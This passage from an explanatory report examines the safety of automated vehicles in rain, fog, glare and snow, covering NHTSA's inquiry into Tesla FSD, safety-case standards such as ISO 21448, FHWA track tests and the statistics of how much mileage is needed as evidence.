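NHTSA also asks for the time between an alert and disengagement. An interval that is too short is dangerous because the driver has no time to prepare if the system stops steering as it sounds the alarm.

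An example with invented times shows how the intervals add up. A car is travelling at 100 km/h on a dry road when low sun blinds its camera. The system takes 2 seconds to recognise this and another 0.5 seconds to alert the driver, who needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking. The car covers 139 metres in those 5 seconds and needs another 49 metres to stop. It can avoid a stopped lorry only if the lorry was at least 188 metres away when the glare began. If the system recognised the glare in half a second, the total would fall by 42 metres. If the alert came one second before impact, the car would hit the lorry 1.5 seconds before the driver could start braking.

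For this reason, the request also covers what the car does before it disengages, such as slowing down. A system that slows the car at the first sign of glare gives the driver more time to take over, even if it doesn't warn them any earlier.

Earlier warnings bring more false ones. NHTSA asks Tesla for counts of correct and false detections, and for details of any change meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, including whether it made the system miss more real cases. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requests the studies behind that decision. A quieter alert could be justified because drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds whenever the sun is low, but a driver looking at the mirror can easily miss a silent yellow message.

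NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car can compensate for. Wipers may deal with ordinary rain, headlamps with darkness, and exposure control with some bright light. The definition still covers fog, dust, and glare too strong for the camera to correct. In its request, NHTSA asks Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and at what visibility or fog density Tesla measured those distances. They are the *d* in the speed formula, and without them nobody outside Tesla can work out whether FSD was driving too fast for what it could detect.

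Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and even with an extension it had to submit whatever it had by then. The July request does not resolve the central allegation. Tesla also had to say whether it intends to file a recall for any of the relevant updates and, if not, give its technical or legal grounds.

### A wrong response and a missing warning

In San Antonio, the vehicle detected the hazard but responded inadequately. In the Tesla crashes, the question is whether the system detected that it was impaired and warned the driver in time. Better sensors could help in both cases, but alone they would not have corrected a planner that responds to possible deep water by slowing down. Even a perfect rule for handing over to the driver has no effect unless the system detects the condition that should trigger it.

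Waymo and Tesla also differ in how they can restrict driving in bad weather. Waymo decides where its cars may drive and could restrict all of them within a day, without relying on passengers to judge the weather. Tesla owners decide when to switch on FSD. Tesla could use software to block it in fog or strong glare, but only where the car recognises the condition, and NHTSA doubts that it does. A block based on weather reports would work for widespread fog but miss low sun on a particular street.

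## Building a safety case for driving in bad weather

Before a company puts an automated vehicle on a wet motorway, it has to explain why it believes the vehicle will be safe there. A safety case is that explanation in writing: an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Suppose a motorway system may drive at up to 80 km/h on wet roads. Its main claim might be that it poses no unreasonable risk there, and the company would have to support this with narrower claims:

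- The system detects vehicles, people and debris far enough ahead to stop.
- It slows down when spray or water on a sensor shortens that distance.
- It reaches a safe stopping place when conditions exceed its limits.

The evidence has to match the claim, so a thousand runs under sprinklers support the first claim only weakly if no other vehicle was throwing up spray.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation within the operational design domain (ODD). Automated driving in fog is therefore compared with human driving in fog, but the US crash counts do not give the human crash rate per mile in those conditions.

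### Harm from a system that works as built

The Waymo car that drove into the flood in San Antonio had no reported broken parts. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of harm under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) explains the standard's main terms. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system that has no fault. It may lie in the specification, for example if nobody wrote down what the car should do in spray, or in performance, if the technology cannot do what the specification requires. A triggering condition activates the weakness.

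Their own example is a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a view for bends. A slower car ahead on a bend is the triggering condition. The radar detects it late, the system brakes late, and the cars collide. The same analysis applied to spray gives this chain:

1. A lorry throws up spray, and fine drops settle on the windscreen in front of the camera.
2. The detector cannot find the lorry in the blurred image.
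3. The planner treats the lane as free and keeps the car at 80 km/h.
4. The lorry brakes for a queue.
5. The car brakes too late and hits it.

Suppose the car is 40 metres behind the lorry, both are doing 80 km/h, and both can brake equally hard. The car avoids a collision only if it starts braking within 1.8 seconds of the lorry. With a normal response time of 0.5 seconds, it stops with 29 metres to spare. If the spray delays detection by another 1.5 seconds, the car hits the lorry. In the spray tests with the nozzle-equipped car, the camera image was for three to four seconds too poor to steer by.

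Engineers can break the chain at several points. A radar may keep track of the lorry while spray blocks the camera's view. A following distance of 100 metres would allow 4.5 seconds and keep the car well outside the spray. The fourth step depends on other traffic, so the same missed detection does no harm if the lorry keeps going. A vehicle can therefore miss lorries in spray many times without crashing, and a company that counts only crashes would not find the weakness.

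ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups by making the vehicle handle known hazardous scenarios safely and by searching for unknown ones, which they continue to do after release.

### A published example with limits on grip

Conrad and Schildbach apply the standard to a trajectory planner designed for German motorways and for several levels of automation, from driver assistance to Level 4. The planner's first ODD allows air temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, wind up to about 74 km/h, friction coefficients from 0.15 to 1.2 and speeds up to 130 km/h.

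The analysis shows two weaknesses in the planner that matter in bad weather. Its simple tyre model assumes that force always rises in proportion to slip, which is wrong near the limit of grip. If friction drops suddenly because of standing water, snow or ice, the planner may choose a path that the car cannot follow. The planner also looks only six seconds ahead, so at high speed the car may not have enough time to stop for an obstacle just beyond that range.

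To fix the short horizon, Conrad and Schildbach limit the speed to what the car can lose in six seconds of braking:

*v*max = 6 s × *μg*

Here *μg* is the maximum deceleration the road allows. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, the limit is about 106 km/h. At 0.15, the lowest value in the first ODD, it is 32 km/h. A car travelling at 130 km/h on such a road would need almost 25 seconds to stop, so the first ODD allowed a combination of speed and friction that the planner could not handle.

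The refined ODD also raises the minimum air temperature to +4 °C and sets a stricter lower limit on friction. A backup planner with a more realistic tyre model runs continuously on a separate computer. It takes over if friction drops suddenly and the main planner finds no workable path.

These changes make the argument more convincing, but they leave much of the difficulty to other parts of the vehicle. The planner relies on a complete list of surrounding objects, so the analysis does not cover a lorry hidden by spray. The planner also needs a cautious friction estimate that holds for the next six seconds, but gentle driving reveals little about grip. ISO 21448 allows a supplier to make such assumptions about the rest of the car if it documents them and the carmaker later checks them. If the carmaker cannot supply a reliable friction estimate, the planner's safety case does not apply to that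 car.

The temperature limit does not exclude every slippery road either. Water, oil and wet leaves can make a road slippery at +10 °C, and a bridge deck can be colder than the air. The limit also rules out much of the German winter, including many days with dry roads.

The work is theoretical. Conrad and Schildbach list combinations that may cause trouble, such as the lowest friction with the softest tyres, but say that only large-scale simulation can confirm them. The simulation they propose would test extreme values only in pairs, because there are too many larger combinations to test.

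### What standards and regulations require

Two further ISO documents help to organise the evidence. ISO 34502, from 2022, describes how to evaluate an automated driving system (ADS) with scenarios. It groups hazards by whether they disturb perception, traffic judgement or vehicle control, so rain on a lens and ice under the tyres belong to different groups and need different tests. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including whether the training and testing data suit the conditions of use. For a system that may drive in snow, this means showing that the data contain enough examples of the relevant kinds of snow. Both documents describe methods but set no pass mark for weather.

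EU Regulation 2022/1426 is binding law on the approval of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated parking. It is in force, and the current consolidated version, with later amendments, dates from 24 March 2026. The original text treats weather as part of the safety assessment in several ways:

- Critical scenarios include environmental conditions such as heavy rain or low sun that dazzles the cameras.
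- "Operational safety" covers hazards without a system fault, including those from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight.
- A "control strategy" covers the response to bad weather and road-surface conditions, such as a lower top speed or a manoeuvre to a safe stop.
- The manufacturer has to describe how the vehicle stays safe when conditions would exceed the ODD.

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. There are two texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own.

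Draft UN Regulation No. 185, the text for countries that approve vehicles, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The other text, a global technical regulation, takes effect through each country's own rules.

Both texts depend heavily on the safety case. In session reports included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the global technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary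 of the March draft, notes that manufacturers must describe the ODD, including weather and lighting.

The first versions do not prescribe how to describe the ODD. GlobalAutoRegs lists a taxonomy for ODD descriptions and improvements to the safety-case requirements as later work. Until there is a taxonomy, authorities will have to compare declarations that may use different weather classes.

A fixed test, such as stopping for a dummy in fog with a visibility of 50 metres, would make vehicles easier to compare. But manufacturers could tune a vehicle to that test, and a single fog density would not suit both a slow shuttle and a motorway lorry. The flexible approach avoids these problems but depends on authorities having enough expertise to question a weak argument. In the United States, NHTSA has so far only asked for comments on possible guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that safety cases are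 among the proposed chapters and that the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

### Roads, tracks, chambers and simulators

No single kind of test can support a whole safety case for bad weather.

| Evidence | Best use | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Road driving | Finding unexpected combinations and measuring how often things go wrong | Bad weather is rare and never repeats exactly |
| Test track | Repeating a manoeuvre with a complete vehicle | Few runs, and often artificial rain or prepared snow |
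| Fog or rain chamber | Measuring detection distance at a known visibility or rain rate | Short distances, low speeds and artificial droplets |
| Simulation | Trying thousands of variations, including dangerous ones | Errors in the models of sensors and weather |
| Injected faults | Checking whether the vehicle notices a degraded sensor | The altered data may not match real weather |

The methods work best when engineers use one to check another. Suppose a simulator predicts that a car will detect a pedestrian dummy at 60 metres in a certain fog, but the real car detects it at only 45 metres in a chamber or on a track with the same measured visibility. With a half-second response on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the simulated car can stop in time from 78 km/h. From the same speed, the real car would still be moving at about 42 km/h when it hit the dummy. Engineers would need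 to correct the simulator before using its results to support a speed limit, even if they had already simulated millions of miles.

Simulated data have to produce the same detections, misses and false alarms as real data for each sensor, so comparing images by eye is not enough. Several of the simulations used in perception research would fail this test because they don't apply the weather's effects to radar data, or they add snow to the air but not to the cars.

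A chamber's length also limits the distances engineers can test. A 30-metre hall is useful for dense fog, but engineers cannot use it to test whether a car detects a person 60 metres away in thinner fog. Thinner fog is probably more common on the road, and cars drive faster in it.

Fault injection tests whether a vehicle can recognise its own degradation. Possenti and colleagues have released a toolkit with 94 routines that alter recorded sensor data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The routines cover hardware, environmental, calibration and software problems, and combinations of them. Each routine has four levels of severity. An engineer can apply a fault to a chosen run of frames, and the toolkit labels every affected frame with the fault's type and severity.

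The labels let an engineer measure how long monitoring software takes to detect a fault. In a recording that runs at 20 frames a second, if the engineer adds lens blur at frame 400 and the software raises an alarm at frame 440, the delay is 2 seconds. The engineer can repeat this test on hundreds of recordings without waiting for rain. However, the toolkit only reproduces symptoms, so a severity level does not correspond to a rain rate or visibility until someone has compared it with real measurements. The published examples show how the faults change images and scans from the Boreas driving dataset, but not how they affect driving. An altered recording also continues unchanged if the car's software brakes because of the fault, so only a simulator or a real vehicle can show what would have happened next.

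### The US Federal Highway Administration's tests

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) paid for some of the few public track tests that compare complete vehicles in bad weather. *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather* (Neumeister and Pape, 2019) describes the first series, which tested five production cars with Level 2 driver assistance at a proving ground in Ohio, three in March 2018 and two in January 2019. The series is now dated because the cars were from model years 2016 and 2018.

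To ice the sensors, the team cooled a car to −9 °C for six hours, sprayed water on it and left it in the cold for another six. No car could keep its lane with ice over the camera. Ice over the radar generally stopped the cars from following another vehicle, although one could still do so at low speed when its camera was clear. Heavy or sustained rain caused problems for all the cars, but light falling snow did not.

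Less predictably, some cars kept their lane better on a wet road, perhaps because white lines stand out more on dark asphalt. The cars also did better on a road fully covered in snow than on one with patchy snow, so testing only on full snow cover could miss a condition they handle worse. On a bend with low sun, they prompted the driver to take over about half the time. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) adds that rain and ice also affected the cars with radar and cameras, but less consistently than the one with only cameras.

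A later series of tests took place in June 2020 and from January to March 2021. Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz report in *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3* that the winter tests compared a production car with Level 2 driver assistance to a Level 3 prototype. The production car used eight cameras, a radar and ultrasonic sensors, while the prototype found its position with lidar and a detailed map. According to the Federal Highway Administration's flyer about the project, *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*, the prototype used aftermarket sensors and open-source software.

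The team let snow build up on the track, usually between 8 and 15 centimetres deep, then drove ruts into it or ploughed a lane. Each vehicle made seven runs in each condition. The table shows how many runs each completed as intended.

| Winter test | Production car | Prototype |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep lane on a clear road | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Keep lane in tyre ruts | 0 of 7, steering did not engage | 6 of 7 |
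| Keep lane on a ploughed road | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Keep lane on ice | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Change lane between ruts | 0 of 7, steering did not engage | 6 of 7 |
| Change from a cleared lane to a rutted one | 0 of 7, left its path | 7 of 7 |
| Cross a junction with snow or slush | 0 of 21, straight on | 19 of 21, turning left |

The prototype was clearly better at keeping its position when snow hid the lane markings. Boyapati and colleagues attribute this to the lidar and the map, which do not depend on painted lines. But the same design caused its failures. In one run in the ruts, it calculated that it was more than 24 metres off its path when it was about 1.5 metres off.

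The counts do not rank the vehicles by safety, and the team did not intend them to. When the production car could not find the lane markings in the ruts, its steering support did not engage, which is reasonable for a system that needs them. It behaved more dangerously at the junction, where it followed a ridge of snow into the next lane and slowed from 25 to 9 mph on the way across. The production car also stopped for a soft dummy car on ice, in a test that the prototype could not take because it could not detect a stopped car.

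In the summer tests, a production car kept its lane in nine of ten runs on a wet road at night, with glare hiding the markings. In the tenth, it handed control back while drifting left, and the team estimates that it would have left the road in less than a second without the test driver.

The report recommends redundancy, meaning extra components that do the same job, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Equip Automated Vehicles with Redundant Driving Automation System Components for Enhanced Safety* (2024) repeats this recommendation. The advice is sensible, but the tests did not compare a vehicle with and without the extra components, so they cannot show how much redundancy would help.

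Seven runs are also too few to show reliability. A vehicle that fails 35% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing all seven. A perfect score on ice therefore rules out only failure rates above roughly a third, and only for that car, speed and stretch of track. These tests are good at finding weaknesses because a handful of runs can reveal them.

### Waymo's account of driving in snow

In October 2025, Waymo described how it was extending its system from rain, fog and freezing temperatures to snow. It said it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, including in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It also uses closed courses to test loss of grip on ice, and simulation to test rare events such as the snowstorm that hit New Orleans the previous winter.

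Waymo says its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road, and that it adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects poor grip. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. The company plans to expand its service only after validation, with guidelines for when vehicles operate in local conditions.

These are Waymo's own claims. The mix of methods is right, but the account gives no failure rates, test results or criteria for deciding when the system is ready. It also omits how many of the snow miles had a human specialist at the wheel, and how they were split between light snow on a cleared road and ice under fresh snow. The system's more than 100 million fully autonomous miles are little evidence of how it performs in snow if nearly all of them were driven in warmer places.

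### How many miles are enough

If a vehicle drives *n* miles and its true failure rate is *λ* per mile, the chance that it has no failures is exp(−*λn*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a certain value, the company needs enough miles for this chance to fall to 5% at that value:

*n* = ln 20 / *λ* ≈ 3/*λ*

Demonstrating a rate of no more than one failure per million miles takes about 3 million miles without a failure. If the claim concerns fog, all 3 million must be in fog. A fleet that meets fog in 1% of its driving must therefore cover 300 million miles, which would take 3,000 cars 1,000 days at 100 miles per car per day.

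A single failure raises the requirement from 3 million to about 4.7 million miles in fog. To show a failure rate below one per 100 million miles, a stricter target close to the fatal crash rate of US drivers in all weather, the fleet would need to drive 300 million miles in fog and 30 billion in total.

The calculation rests on five assumptions:

- The failure rate is the same for every mile in the condition.
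- One failure does not make another more or less likely.
- The vehicle and its software stay the same throughout.
- The test miles resemble later driving in place, speed and severity of weather.
- The company notices and counts every failure.

Most of these assumptions are harder to defend in bad weather. Thin fog and dense fog have different failure rates, so 3 million miles of mostly thin fog reveal little about dense fog. A storm can cause many failures in one evening. During 1,000 days of driving, the company will update its software many times, and it then has to argue that miles driven with earlier versions still count. A company that withdraws its cars before every storm may be acting responsibly, but it gathers no storm miles.

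A company can seek out bad weather instead of waiting for it, as Waymo has done with snow. If a company drove 50,000 miles in snow without a failure, it could claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate in snow was below one per 17,000 miles. That would be useful early evidence, but it is about 60 times weaker than a claim of one failure per million miles.

Counting less serious events also helps. If a car is late to detect a lorry in spray once per 10,000 miles, a company can measure that rate within a few hundred thousand miles, long before a crash. The company then needs a separate argument for how often late detection leads to a crash, because that rate depends on traffic and following distance.

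### Why the chances cannot simply be multiplied

Since nobody can drive enough miles to measure very rare crashes directly, safety cases often break them into steps and multiply the chances. The following numbers are invented. A car that may not drive in dense fog meets it once per 10,000 miles. The ODD monitor misses the fog 1 time in 100. One in 10 of those misses ends in a crash because the car does not detect an obstacle in time. The result is

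1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000

or one crash per 10 million miles.

One team may test the fog monitor while another tests the object detector, each on its own set of foggy recordings. If the monitor misses the fog in 1% of encounters and the detector fails in 10%, multiplying the two figures to estimate how often both fail assumes that the failures are independent. This is unlikely if both use the same camera. The multiplication is correct only if the detector's failure rate applies to encounters in which the monitor has already missed the fog.

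Suppose that 100 million miles of driving include 10,000 fog encounters, and that the weaknesses of the monitor and the detector appear only in the densest tenth of these. The camera image is then so featureless that the monitor sometimes classifies it as an empty road, and the detector finds no objects.

| | Encounters | Missed by the monitor | Detector fails | Both fail, causing a crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
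| If failures are independent | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Shared cause: densest fog | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Shared cause: other fog | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor still misses 1% of all encounters and the detector still fails in 10%, so both teams' test results are unchanged. But the car now crashes once per million miles instead of once per 10 million, and the separate tests would not reveal this tenfold error in the safety case.

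Two measures reduce the problem. The monitor can use evidence from a different source, such as a roadside visibility reading or a comparison between camera and radar detections. Engineers can also test the monitor and detector together in the same fog and count how often both fail. To show at 95% confidence that both fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, they need about 3,000 encounters without a joint failure. Collecting that many on the road would take 30 million miles in this example. A fog chamber can produce encounters much faster, but 3,000 runs in one artificial fog would not be 3,000 independent encounters.

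### A narrower ODD or a more capable vehicle

A company that cannot show that its vehicle is safe in fog can exclude fog from the ODD. It then needs much less evidence, but still needs some, because fog can form during a journey.

Suppose a company allows fog to cause at most 10 crashes per 100 million miles of total driving, and its cars meet dense fog 10,000 times in that distance. If they drive on through it for an average of 10 miles each time, they cover 100,000 miles in fog, and the crash rate there must stay below one per 10,000 miles. Showing this takes about 30,000 miles in fog without a crash. If the cars instead recognise the fog and stop safely within a mile, they cover at most 10,000 miles in it. The acceptable rate is then one crash per 1,000 miles, which takes about 3,000 crash-free miles in fog to show.

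In this example, a narrow ODD therefore makes the evidence about ten times easier to collect, provided the monitor reliably detects fog. Each time it misses the fog, the car drives the full 10 miles in conditions where there is little evidence that it is safe. The stop also has to be safe for other traffic.

Starting only in good weather does not prevent such cases. Under the planner's refined limit of +4 °C, a car could set off at +6 °C on a dry evening. Air usually cools by about 0.65 °C for every 100 metres of climb, so a 400-metre climb would take the car below its limit. It would then have to stop, hand over to a person or turn back, perhaps on an icy bridge. The company could require +8 °C at the start of any hilly trip, but that would rule out these trips on many days when nothing would have gone wrong.

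Suspending robotaxi service in a storm can also lead to crashes, because some passengers drive themselves instead. If the automated vehicles would have been safer than those drivers, a very cautious ODD prevents robotaxi crashes but may cause others that the company's figures do not include.

Proving that a car can handle more kinds of weather avoids many of these stops, but each kind has its own triggering conditions and exposure problem. Snow alone includes fresh snow, slush, ruts and hidden ice, and the FHWA tests suggest that a car can do well in one and badly in another. A company can reasonably start with a narrow ODD, collect evidence from deliberate tests outside it, and widen it one condition at a time.

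Even with a narrow ODD, some tests have to go beyond its boundary. If the ODD requires at least 100 metres of visibility, but fog can reduce visibility to 50 metres before the car reaches a safe place to stop, the company has to test the car at 50 metres.
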